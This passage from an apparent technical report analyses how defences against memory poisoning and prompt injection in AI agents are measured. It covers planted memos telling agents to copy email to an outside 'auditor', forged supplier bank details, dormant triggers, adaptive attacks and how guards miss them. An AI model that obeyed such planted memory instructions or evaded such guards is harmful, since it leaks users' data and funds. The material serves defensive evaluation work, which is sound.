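The check before storing removed 89% of the harm from single records, 64% from dormant ones and 56% from those that worked together. Gao and colleagues explain the two lower figures by noting that a check that reads one record at a time can't detect harm that doesn't exist yet. This explanation is convincing for records that work together but less so for dormant ones. Their example of a dormant record is a standing order to copy financial reports to an outside address, which a careful reader would question as soon as it arrived.

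Favouring reliable sources at retrieval cut the harm from combined records by two thirds but did little against the other two kinds. Attacks that use combined records are easy to disrupt because they usually need every record. Under defences that act before storage, the system stored the records but failed to retrieve them all in 38.6% of cases. When it did retrieve them all, 83.6% of cases ended in harm.

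This affects how a tester should count a promotion gate's refusals. If the gate refuses one of the three remarks, its promotion-prevention rate by record is only 33%, although it may have stopped the attack. If it refuses two remarks in every set but always promotes the one with the address, the rate is 67%, but the attack might still work. For attacks like this, the tester should count sets as well as records, and run the later task to check whether the promoted remarks can still do harm.

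### Poisoning or an ordinary mistake?

An agent can also give a wrong answer because its memory system works poorly. Gao and colleagues checked for this by repeating tasks with the poison removed from the retrieved memories and everything else unchanged. Depending on the kind of attack, 89% to 96% of the poisoned answers became correct, so the poison had caused most of them.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) excludes an agent's ordinary mistakes from the attack success rate. A question is eligible only if the agent answers it correctly both with no memory and with a clean memory. The rate is the share of eligible questions on which a poisoned memory leads the agent to the attacker's answer. Suppose an agent with a poisoned memory gives the attacker's answer to 40 questions out of 100, but it got 10 of those 40 wrong with a clean memory. If the other 90 of the 100 questions are eligible,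 the rate is 30 / 90, or 33%, rather than 40%.

In their tests the correction is small, because agents with clean memories made mistakes on fewer than 4% of questions. But the method can detect attacks that involve no false text. In one, the attacker affects which of its genuine experiences the agent keeps. Agents then gave the attacker's answer on 52% to 84% of eligible multiple-choice questions, depending on the model. In another, the attacker changes only the order in which the agent works its experiences into memory, and the range was 37% to 95%. A content screen would find nothing in either case. Pan and colleagues don't show that an outsider could control these choices in a working product, so the figures measure how sensitive agents are to them, not how often such attacks occur.

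The experiment on order also shows why comparing with a clean memory may not be enough. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 57.9% of the eligible questions incorrectly when the experiences were in the attacker's order, and 22.5% when the same experiences were in random order. Nearly two fifths of the failures might therefore have happened by chance, without an attacker.

For an agent like the bookkeeping assistant, the eligibility rule would exclude the question the attacker cares about, "What is the merchant's account number?", because nobody can answer it without a memory or some other record. For such facts, a tester can still compare a clean memory with a poisoned one, but has to drop the condition that the agent answers correctly with no memory.

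### Removing the poison and keeping the rest

The repair stage of MemSecBench measures what happens after someone suspects that a memory is wrong. Every case uses the same neutral request, which doesn't identify the poison. The tester then compares the memory before and after, and ignores what the agent says it deleted. A repair succeeds if the poison is gone or neutralised and every useful memory on the tester's list is still there. Among the cases in which the poison had been stored, the average results were:

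| | All useful memories kept | At least one useful memory lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poison removed | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Poison still there | 6.4% | 7.3% |

The agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases, but in about a third of those they also destroyed a memory the user needed. An agent fails the test if even one useful memory is missing, so a longer list of useful memories would make the test stricter.

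Repair depended on the whole set-up, not only on the memory system. With the same memory system (A-MEM) and model (GPT-5.5), OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of the poisoned memories and Hermes 24.0%. Better repair also did not bring much better resistance to attacks. When Chen and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's own memory files with A-MEM and kept DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, successful repairs rose from 46.3% to 87.6%, but successful attacks fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%.

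*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, combines the two sides of repair with a check on whether the poison comes back:

recovery score = harmonic mean of (share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to re-emergence

Suppose a repair removes 90% of the poison and keeps 60% of the useful memory. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72. Multiplying this by a resistance to re-emergence of 0.75 gives a score of 0.54. Doing nothing scores zero because it removes no poison, and wiping the memory scores zero because it keeps nothing useful. In a test with 30 poisoned entries, detectors that look for injection phrases and leaked secrets scored 0.036 because they missed plausible falsehoods, as Aegis's screen had. Recording where each memory came from and being able to restore an earlier version worked much better. But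 every automatic method that spared the useful facts failed when a single entry mixed poison with a true fact from a trusted source. The system's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

Deleting poisoned memories may not correct the agent's work. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which three poisoned memories held the same wrong conclusion in different forms. Several repair methods deleted them, but the agent still gave a wrong answer because earlier steps in its work had already relied on them. The agent recovered only when the system also repeated the affected steps and looked up the evidence again. This is a single case, but the bookkeeping assistant could easily have the same problem. If it drew up May's payments before anyone deleted the false account number from its memory, the number is still in the payment list, so a test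 of the repair has to include drawing up that list again.

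## How do the four rates trade off against one another?

A stricter screen detects more attacks but also drops more genuine emails. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Take one screen on its own. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, and let M be the cost of a missed attack and F the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per item is

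cost = b(1 − d)M + (1 − b)fF

Lowering the threshold a little raises d by Δd and f by Δf. This saves bMΔd in missed attacks and adds (1 − b)FΔf in false alarms, so it is worth doing until the two are equal:

Δd / Δf = (1 − b)F / (bM)

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) derives the same condition and shows that, if a higher score always means stronger evidence, only one point on the curve meets it.

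If 1 item in 1,000 is malicious and a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the best slope is 0.999 / (0.001 × 500), or about 2. The company should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least two points of detection. If attacks are ten times rarer, the best slope is about 20 and the threshold should be much stricter. Companies rarely know their base rate, so it makes sense to try several values.

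Here is the formula applied to some of Liu's results on AgentDojo, with 1 malicious item per 1,000 and a false alarm costing 1 unit:

| Screen | Detection | False positives | Cost per 1,000 items, miss costs 500 | Cost per 1,000 items, miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 500 | 50 |
| PIGuard, default threshold | 73.1% | 20% | 334 | 213 |
| PIGuard, strict threshold | 2.1% | 1% | 499 | 59 |
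| Horizon-Labs, strict threshold | 82.2% | 1% | 99 | 19 |

When the loss from a miss is 500, PIGuard leads to a much smaller total loss at its noisy default threshold than at the 1% false-positive rate that researchers use to compare detectors. When the loss from a miss is 50, PIGuard is worse than no screen at either threshold. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), which covers the inspection of structures for hidden damage, describes the same situation, in which some detectors are so weak that the best decision is the same whatever they find. A flag is worth acting on only if d / f is greater than (1 − b)F / (bM). For PIGuard at its default, d / f is about 3.7, which is enough when the loss from a miss is 500 and the right-hand side is 2, but not when the loss is 50 and the right-hand side is 20.

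The same arithmetic applies to an action guard. The second stage of auto mode's classifier cuts wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises misses on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worth having unless a miss does more than about 780 times as much harm as a wrong block. For artificial examples of data theft, where Anthropic found that misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%, that threshold rises to about 2,100 times.

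Auto mode also keeps F low, because the agent usually has to retry only once after a wrong block. A low F favours using the first stage alone, but a session is limited to twenty blocks. If the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, an agent would reach that limit after about 235 of them, and a person would have to step in.

### When two defences miss the same attacks

Suppose 1,000 attacks meet a screen that detects 80% of them, so 200 get through. If a gate then refuses 90% of those, 20 remain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this multiplication is the usual argument for defence in depth, and that it needs correcting when the layers don't fail independently.

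The gate's 90% may have been measured on all kinds of attack, but in use the gate receives only those that got past the screen. If it refuses 60% of them, 80 attacks remain, four times as many as expected. Medical testing has the same problem. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when the results of two tests tend to agree, the second test finds a smaller share of the cases the first missed.

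The correction is a covariance term, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives in this form:

share missed by both = (miss rate 1 × miss rate 2) + covariance

In the example, 0.08 = (0.2 × 0.1) + 0.06. The worst possible result is 0.1, which happens when the screen misses everything that the gate misses.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for action guards. One guard was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models prompted to judge each action. Of the 1,119 actions in the test, 560 were dangerous enough to block.

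| Pair of guards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. For the two language models, this gives ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. The mixed pair is equivalent to about two.

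A guard's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the other guards. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern guard's misses by a fifth, but the language models already stopped every additional attack it caught. Yang also counted the extra dangerous actions that a further guard would catch when added to each of the four possible sets of three language models. Across the four sets, the pattern guard would catch 86 and a fourth language model would catch 22. These totals treat passing an action to a person as a miss. If that counts as a catch, the totals are 31 and 21, so the advantage of mixing types of guard depends partly on whether somebody reviews those actions properly.

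A guard can be independent and still be weak, and the pattern guard missed 52.9% of a set of actions that its patterns were not written for. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the guards, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid matching them.

For the bookkeeping assistant, a screen and a promotion gate that both judge wording would probably miss the same politely worded false account number. A gate that looks for confirmation elsewhere should catch more of what the screen misses. A person provides another kind of check, but becomes less reliable with use. Anthropic found that its testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. A guard that sends too many false alarms can therefore make the person reviewing them less reliable.

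Overlap also explains how a gate's measured rate can fall while the system gets safer. Return to the 1,000 attacks, of which 200 pass the screen and 80 also pass the gate. The company makes the screen stricter, and it now detects 90%:

| | Old screen | Stricter screen |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that pass the screen | 200 | 100 |
| Refused by the gate | 120 | 45 |
| Promotion-prevention rate | 60% | 45% |
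| Attacks that enter trusted memory | 80 | 55 |

The gate hasn't changed. The stricter screen removed 100 attacks, 75 of which the gate would have refused anyway. A team judged only on the gate's rate would have a reason to oppose the stricter screen.

### How false positives add up

An attack gets through only if every defence misses it, but a genuine item is lost if any one of them makes a mistake. Suppose a supplier's real account number has to pass three checks with false-positive rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one check stops it is

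1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9%. If the checks make their mistakes on the same items, the figure can be as low as 3%, and if they never do, it is 6%. So overlap, which is bad for detection, is good for false positives.

Calculations like this can't replace a test of the whole system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. Combining the results of defences measured one at a time predicted a false-refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled system's rate was 83%. The same method also underestimated how many attacks got through.

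The three percentages in the example can be combined only because they apply to the same item, which is not usually the case. Suppose that in a month the assistant reads 1,000 genuine emails, considers 200 useful facts for promotion and attempts 50 authorised payments. At the same three rates, it loses about 10 emails, 4 facts and 1.5 payments. Adding the rates gives 6%, which isn't the share of anything. Even the total of 15.5 mistakes is not very informative, because a lost newsletter matters less than a late payment. The tester can weight each count by the harm a mistake of that kind does and add up the results, or count the tasks that failed.

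### One attack against six defences

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested defences at several points against the same attack. The attacker puts a memo in a company's document store, written like a compliance rule, with an instruction to copy all outgoing email to an outside "auditor". In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. After two unrelated sessions, the user asks for a draft of a project update in the fourth.

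Leong ran this attack 40 times for each combination of nine open-weight models and seven set-ups (six different defences and no defence), and did the same number of runs without an attack, for a total of 5,040 runs. All nine models stored the rule. The table leaves out two models whose results changed when Leong repeated some of the tests.

| Defence | Attack success | What happened |
|---|---|---|
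| None | 99.6% | |
| Two filters on the user's request | 100% with either | The memo never passed through them |
| Small classifier on retrieved documents | 100% | It checked the memo and never removed it |
| Small language model on retrieved documents | 100% | It checked the memo and never flagged it |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 100% | The agents followed the stored rule instead |
| Removing the tool that recalls memories | 0% | The agents could not look up the rule |

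The number of runs makes these results look more precise than they are. Nearly every model did the same thing all 40 times, so, as Leong acknowledges, the study effectively has closer to nine observations than 5,040.

The filters checked the user's request rather than the documents, so making them more accurate would not have helped. The two checks on documents were too weak. When Leong showed the memo to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each model flagged it all 50 times and flagged none of ten harmless compliance documents. Leong tested the models only on single documents, so we don't know how well they would protect a working agent.

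Removing the recall tool worked only when the agent had no other way to reach the memo. In tests on other models, Mistral Large 3 sent the email to the attacker in 39 of 40 runs without the tool, because it reread the memo in the document store. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 22 runs and GLM-5 in 13. GPT-5.1 did so in about three quarters of runs when it lost the recall tool for the last session only, and never when it lost document search as well.

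The agents attempted every harmless email without the recall tool, but those emails didn't require any memory. An assistant that can't recall its suppliers' details can't pay them, so removing the tool could take away most of the agent's usefulness. Leong also tried a gentler defence, which keeps the tool but strips unauthorised addresses and forwarding rules from what it returns. Attack success fell from 100% to 0% on the three models with usable results, though an attacker might get around this defence by disguising the address.

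Another of Leong's experiments shows how a task can make an agent look safe. GPT-5.4 stored the rule but sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs. It sent no email to anyone, because the user had asked only for a draft and supplied no news to put in it. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in all 20 runs.

### What four memory defences cost

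In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of defences more thoroughly, and against an adaptive attacker. Their agent is an email assistant. The attacker's email plants a memory that stays inactive until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, and then makes the assistant send the user's message to the attacker. An automated search rewrote the email for each combination of subject, memory system and defence. The researchers then tested the best versions on 20 new cases for each pairing of memory system and defence, four for each of five subjects, after 100 harmless sessions.

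They measured utility on seven kinds of task, from recalling a fact the user had mentioned to answering an email with information from an earlier session. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that stores chunks of past conversations and retrieves the most similar ones:

| Defence | Attack success | Average task success | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's earlier answers (95% to 25%) |
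| Store nothing once a session has opened the inbox | 5% | 71% | Recalling anything from those sessions (100% to 0%) |
| Store chunks of at most 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Replies that combine memory and email (100% to 70%) |
| Block sending after reading the inbox or a memory from such a session | 0% | 71% | Replying to an email as instructed (100% to 0%) |

The last defence guarantees that this attack fails, because the planted memory always carries a label that blocks sending. It has the same average utility as storing nothing from inbox sessions, but the two would suit different users. Piet and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the seven task scores, which is zero if any score is zero. It is zero for both defences and 88% for the limit on chunk length, which lowers several scores but none to zero.

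Piet and colleagues expected replies that combine an email with earlier memories to fail under the blocking policy, because they require the agent to read the inbox and then send, which the policy forbids. But their results show a 100% success rate for these replies. If the true figure is zero, the policy's average utility is about 56% rather than 71%.

The best choice depends on what the user does with the assistant. Piet and colleagues weight the seven tasks differently for different kinds of user. For someone who mainly wants the assistant to remember things, utility is about 91% when the assistant stores nothing from inbox sessions and 87% when it stores only the user's messages. For someone who mostly handles email, the figures are 72% and 90%. The weights are the researchers' guesses, since there are no public data on how people use such assistants, but a company could substitute its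 own.

Each 5% attack success rate represents one success in 20 cases. The attack also succeeded once in 20 when the assistant had no memory, so those remaining successes may not have come through memory. The limit on chunk length is the least reliable of the four defences. With a memory that the agent edits as a list, attack success stayed at 85% because the attacker could write an instruction short enough to fit within the limit.

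### Checking at storage and again at retrieval

Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, a defence that combines a rule for saving memories with a second check when the agent retrieves them. With the strictest saving rule and the retrieval check, politely worded attacks succeeded from start to finish less than 12% of the time on the three stronger models. On the small Llama model, they succeeded 20% of the time, where the saving rule alone had let in 77%.

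The second check, at retrieval, seems to have helped Llama considerably, but it doesn't explain the whole drop. Without any defence, agents acted on only about 60% of the poisoned memories they retrieved. If that applied here, 77% stored would have led to at most 46% attack success even without the check, which accounts for about half of the drop. On the stronger models, where the rule alone let in 15%, the same calculation gives 9%, so the check may have added little to the strictest rule. Torres and colleagues report end-to-end success only with the check on, so its contribution is unclear.

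The middle saving rule shows how a formula can settle a trade-off without anyone noticing. A language model scores each candidate memory, and ordinary code calculates

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and rejects anything that scores 0.6 or more. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow and 0.1 for contact information. The origin score is 0.5 for an email from a client and 0.2 for one from an untrusted sender. Even an outright instruction in a client's email therefore scores only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and passes. The merchant's supposed new account number, as contact information, would score 0.05. A separate usefulness score can still reject a memory, but a supplier's bank details are obviously useful. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this rule let in 70% to 84% of the politely worded attacks.

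On most models, the strictest rule or the retrieval check only slightly reduced how closely the agents' answers matched the reference, lowering the score by 0.01 to 0.04. But the simulated week had only 32 emails and calendar events, and Piet and colleagues' results suggest that attackers who knew about the defence would have been more successful.

### Refuse early, or store and restrict?

The main argument for strict screening at the start is that poisoned memory is hard to control once stored. It can cause harm during a task that nobody tested, as when GPT-5.4 was finally asked to send an email. It is also hard to remove. Four of Leong's nine models regularly saved the attacker's material in more than one entry, so deleting the forwarding rule could leave the attacker's address behind. A restriction on one tool may also fail if the agent can reach the same text through another.

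However, early screening happens when the least information is available. When the merchant's email arrives, nobody has asked for a payment and there may be nothing to compare the new account with. A screen strict enough to block the forged change would also block a real one, and users may never learn what it blocked.

The alternative is to store outside claims freely, label their origin, and be strict about promoting or acting on them. ZoneClaw works this way, and its agents still completed 95% of users' tasks under attack. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant reads 3,000 emails a month and makes 40 payments, two of them to accounts known only from an email. A screen with a 1% false-positive rate would drop about 30 genuine emails. Confirming the two payments would take two phone calls, and the calls would also expose a forged account that no check on wording could detect.

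This approach fails if the labels get lost when the agent summarises its notes, or if the developer leaves a dangerous action off the list. It also can't prevent harm that requires no action, such as a false figure in a report that the user then relies on. The restriction also has to be narrow. Piet and colleagues' policy blocks every message after the inbox has been opened, and a similar policy for a bookkeeping assistant could block every payment based on an emailed invoice. CaMeL tracks individual values, which would let a policy interrupt only the payments whose account number came from outside.

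For the bookkeeping assistant, storing and restricting is the better choice, because the worst harm requires one kind of action, which a person can confirm with little effort. The assistant should still have a screen for blatant instructions, set to raise few false alarms. An agent that mainly gives advice has no such final step to guard, so it needs stricter rules about what it stores. These conclusions rest more on the structure of the problem than on a direct comparison, since Leong and Piet and colleagues tested each defence separately, and Torres and colleagues combined two but did not use an adaptive attacker.

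### A scorecard for the bookkeeping assistant

One table can hold everything a tester needs to compare two set-ups. Suppose the tester makes 1,000 runs with a forged change to a supplier's bank details and 1,000 with a genuine one. In each run, the user later asks the assistant to pay the supplier. If the new account isn't in trusted memory, the assistant asks the user which account to pay. All the numbers are invented.

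| | Forged emails | Genuine emails |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Detected: 600 of 1,000 (60%) | Wrongly flagged: 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Promotion gate | Refused: 240 of 300 (80%) | Promoted: 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Action guard | Unauthorised payments blocked: 40 of 50 (80%) | Authorised payments wrongly blocked: 18 of 918 (2%) |
| Whole assistant, defences on | Attacker paid: 10 of 1,000 (1%) | Task completed: 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
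| Whole assistant, defences off | Attacker paid: 420 of 1,000 (42%) | Task completed: 950 of 1,000 (95%) |

Multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.6%, but the attacker was paid in only 1% of runs because the agent did not always act on the forged emails and notes that got through. It made a note of 300 of the 400 forged emails that passed the screen, and it tried to pay the attacker in 50 of the 60 runs in which the gate promoted the note. A new model might do both every time, and then 16 payments would get through instead of 10, even with the same three miss rates.

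The defences reduce the number of completed tasks by 50 per 1,000, but the screen wrongly flagged only 20 genuine emails and the guard wrongly blocked only 18 payments. Even if each of those mistakes ruined a task, at least 12 of the lost tasks must have another cause. The 100 genuine account changes that the gate refused to promote are therefore the first place to look for an improvement.

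## How far can a measured rate be trusted, in tests and in live use?

Many of the best results for agents' defences show no false positives or no successful attacks. Most of these results come from a few dozen trials, which is too few to show that the true rate is close to zero.

### What a count of zero allows

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. The textbook formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n), where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of trials. This formula fails when p̂ is zero because the interval then has no width. After 30 trials without a failure, for example, it would give a failure rate of exactly zero, with no margin of error.

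The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from the possible true rate p instead of the observed share. It includes every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When p̂ is zero, solving for p gives

highest plausible rate = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²) ≈ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

ZoneClaw's gate promoted the attacker's rule in 0 of 30 trials, so its true failure rate could be as high as 11%. *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026), another paper on the experiment with six defences, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing from the malicious memo in 100 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 3.7%.

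A larger test covered SENTINEL, a defence against forged records of an agent's own reasoning. For example, an attacker might forge a record that another system has already checked a batch of patient data, so that the agent skips the check. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested SENTINEL on 326 harmless records, 26 put together by hand and 300 captured from three agents with clean memories. SENTINEL rejected none of them, so its false-positive rate on such records is probably below about 1.2%. At that upper limit, an agent that writes 1,000 such records a day would lose about 12 of them.

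The formula can also show how many trials a result is based on. Karamchandani and colleagues report running 50 trials for each attack test, and no successes in 50 trials gives an upper limit of 7.1%. For their online shopping agent, they report no successes but an upper limit of 11.4%. That is the limit for 30 trials, so this result may be based on fewer trials than the others.

Small counts above zero are just as uncertain. Two of the memory defences that Piet and colleagues tested each had an attack success rate of 5%, or one success in 20. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.9% to 24%.

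(The Wilson interval allows for error in both directions. If only the upper limit matters, 3 / n is a good approximation for a count of zero. It gives 0.9% for 326 trials.)

### Repeating one attack many times

These formulas assume that the trials are independent. Running the same attack 40 times shows how consistently the agent responds to that attack, but very little about how it would respond to others.

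Leong's experiment used one malicious document and set the models to give the same output each time, as far as possible. Two of the models could not recall the stored rule and made one up, and each repeated its own made-up rule identically in all 40 runs. With each of the four filters, the attack succeeded in 320 of 360 runs, or 88.9%, with a confidence interval that Leong gives as 85% to 92%. But the results did not vary within a model, and counting models instead of runs gives 8 out of 9, with an interval of 57% to 98%. This wider interval covers only the variation between models, because the experiment used just one document.

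Rewording an attack helps less than it seems to. If each attack has m variants, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same attack, then

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a tester rewords each of 10 attacks 30 times, and the outcomes for rewordings of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials give about as much information as 19 independent ones. If none of the 300 succeeds, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 17%, not the 1.3% that 300 independent trials would give. The tester can't estimate the correlation when every trial has the same outcome, so the cautious choice is to count only the 10 original attacks, which gives an upper limit of 28%.

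This weakens SENTINEL's attack results. Karamchandani and colleagues generated the forged records from a small pool of templates for each agent, so their 50 trials contained far fewer than 50 different attacks. They also analysed those templates to compile SENTINEL's list of suspicious phrases, much as PIGuard was trained on material from one of its benchmarks.

### When the judge makes mistakes

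Ordinary code can check the outcome of an AgentDojo attack, but other tests need an LLM judge because the outcome depends on meaning, such as whether a reworded note still contains the attacker's claim. The judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from this relationship:

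reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving it for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% gives an attack success rate of 5%, the true rate is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or about 3.2%. In 1,000 runs, about 32 attacks would succeed. The judge would correctly identify about 31 of them and wrongly count about 19 of the 968 failures as successes.

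With this judge, the measured attack success rate would be 2% even for a perfect defence. The judge overstates true rates below about 29% and understates higher ones. It also makes good defences look more alike. If two defences have true rates of 1% and 4%, their measured rates would be 2.9% and 5.7%, so a fourfold difference would look like a twofold one.

The correction needs both of the judge's error rates, but papers often publish only how often the judge agreed with people. On MemSecBench, described earlier, the judge agreed with the human annotators on about 91% of a sample. If it was wrong about the final harm in 9% of cases, and every mistake went in the same direction, the true attack success rate could be about 41% or 59% instead of the reported 50.3%.

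Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this. Suppose the judge classified 50 of 1,000 runs as successful attacks, and its sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 98% were estimated from 100 successful and 100 failed attacks labelled by people. The interval for the true rate would run from 0% to about 6%. With 1,000 labelled failures and the same specificity, it would narrow to between 1.6% and 5.1%. Labelling more successes would hardly help, because when few attacks succeed, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using it to decide how to divide the rest of the labelling.

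A better judge reduces the problem, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that judges still make mistakes after developers improve their prompts or train them on human labels.

 

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as on the labelled runs. A new defence can change these rates, for instance by making agents follow attacks only partly, because partial successes are harder to judge. Runs without any attack are an easy way to check specificity. Leong's automatic checks recorded no successful attack in 2,520 such runs. The 0% false-positive rate Leong reports from them describes the test's success check, not how often a defence blocks harmless content.

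### Attackers who adapt

Detection and block rates measured on a fixed set of attacks tend to be too high. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, usually succeeds more often than those attacks do.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, using the most successful attack of each type against each defence. With the small model Qwen3-4B as the agent, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across the defences, and adaptive attacks 41.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard.

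SENTINEL did worse. In the main tests, the attacker knew the format of the agent's memory but not how the defence worked. In a preliminary test with an attacker who knew SENTINEL's patterns, its most important layer gave no significant protection. The other four layers are unlikely to make up for that, because removing the most important layer on the medical agent raised attack success to 100%, while removing any one of the others left it at 0%.

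A defence may hold up in a test only because the attack was weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls from outside the model. Attack success averaged 4.2% with a standard attack and 2.6% with an adaptive one. According to the paper, the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. In one of the three applications, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so that part of the test could not show whether Progent helped.

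The measured rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) was Gemini 4 Argon. Against it, 13% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could query the model 150 times, and 34% succeeded at the largest budget. Gray Swan's tracker reports a 2.3% success rate against the same model within 15 attacks. The two tests differ in other ways too, but 2.3% and 34% give very different impressions of the model.

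Testers should publish what the attacker knew and could observe, including whether the attacker knew how the defence worked, saw its scores or decisions, and could read the model's reasoning. In the *Agent Swarms* tests, attacks were stronger when the attacker could read that reasoning. Testers should also state the number of attempts per scenario, whether the attacker learned the result of each attempt before making the next, and whether the success rate is per attempt or per scenario.

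Based on its own tests of agents, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, also recommends adaptive evaluations and repeated attempts. It suggests looking at results for each of the attacker's tasks as well as the average. An agent with a good average could resist almost every attack but still carry out a request to change a supplier's bank details.

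### What MemShield's guarantee covers

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, describes a defence with a mathematical limit on its false positives. When an agent retrieves a batch of memories for a request, MemShield checks them for coordinated poison, meaning at least two entries from the same attack. Its first check uses no language model and flags the batch if too many entries share an author, a time of writing or a context. If the batch passes, a language model scores each entry, and MemShield flags the batch if the highest score exceeds a threshold. The limit on false positives concerns this threshold.

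To set the threshold, the tester scores N batches known to be clean. Say N is 30 and the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new clean batch is the same kind of batch as those 30, it is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in a ranking of all the scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes first or second, which has a probability of 2/31, or 6.5%. This method, called split conformal prediction, works with any language model. Deshmukh and colleagues state the limit as

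false-positive rate ≤ α + 1 / (N + 1)

where α is a target that the tester chooses. With α = 5% and N = 30, the limit is 8.2%.

The guarantee holds only if the clean batches in live use are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, roughly meaning that both come from the same source in no particular order. A company may break this condition if it starts dealing with a new kind of supplier or changes how its agent writes notes.

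The limit is also an average over all the sets of 30 clean batches that the tester might have drawn, so any particular set can produce a threshold that is too low. In the example above, there is about an 18% chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 10%.

More importantly, the limit applies only to the language model's check, and the first check adds false positives of its own. Deshmukh and Das tested 48 combinations of language model, retrieval system and dataset. The false-positive rate of the whole system averaged 9.6% and exceeded 10% in 23 of them. They state in the abstract that the whole system stays within the 8.2% limit, but the 9.6% average contradicts this. With the model Mistral-7B, the threshold rose to the maximum possible score, so the language model could not flag anything. The 6.4% false-positive rate with that model must have come entirely from the first check.

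Each combination had only 30 clean batches, so a rate above 10% means four or more false positives. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend setting the threshold again with at least 200 clean batches.

A limit on false positives does not guarantee detection, since a check that never flags anything also meets it. MemShield detected 99% of the poisoned batches in the main tests. It detected 73% or 87%, depending on the signal, when attackers disguised one of the three signals used by the first check, and 47% when they disguised all three. MemShield does not cover single poisoned entries, because it has nothing to compare them with, yet one entry is enough for the merchant's impostor.

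### Measuring without labels

Testers know which emails are malicious because they planted them, but nobody knows this in live use. Correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers. The report also found no settled standards for monitoring, and one workshop participant said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results.

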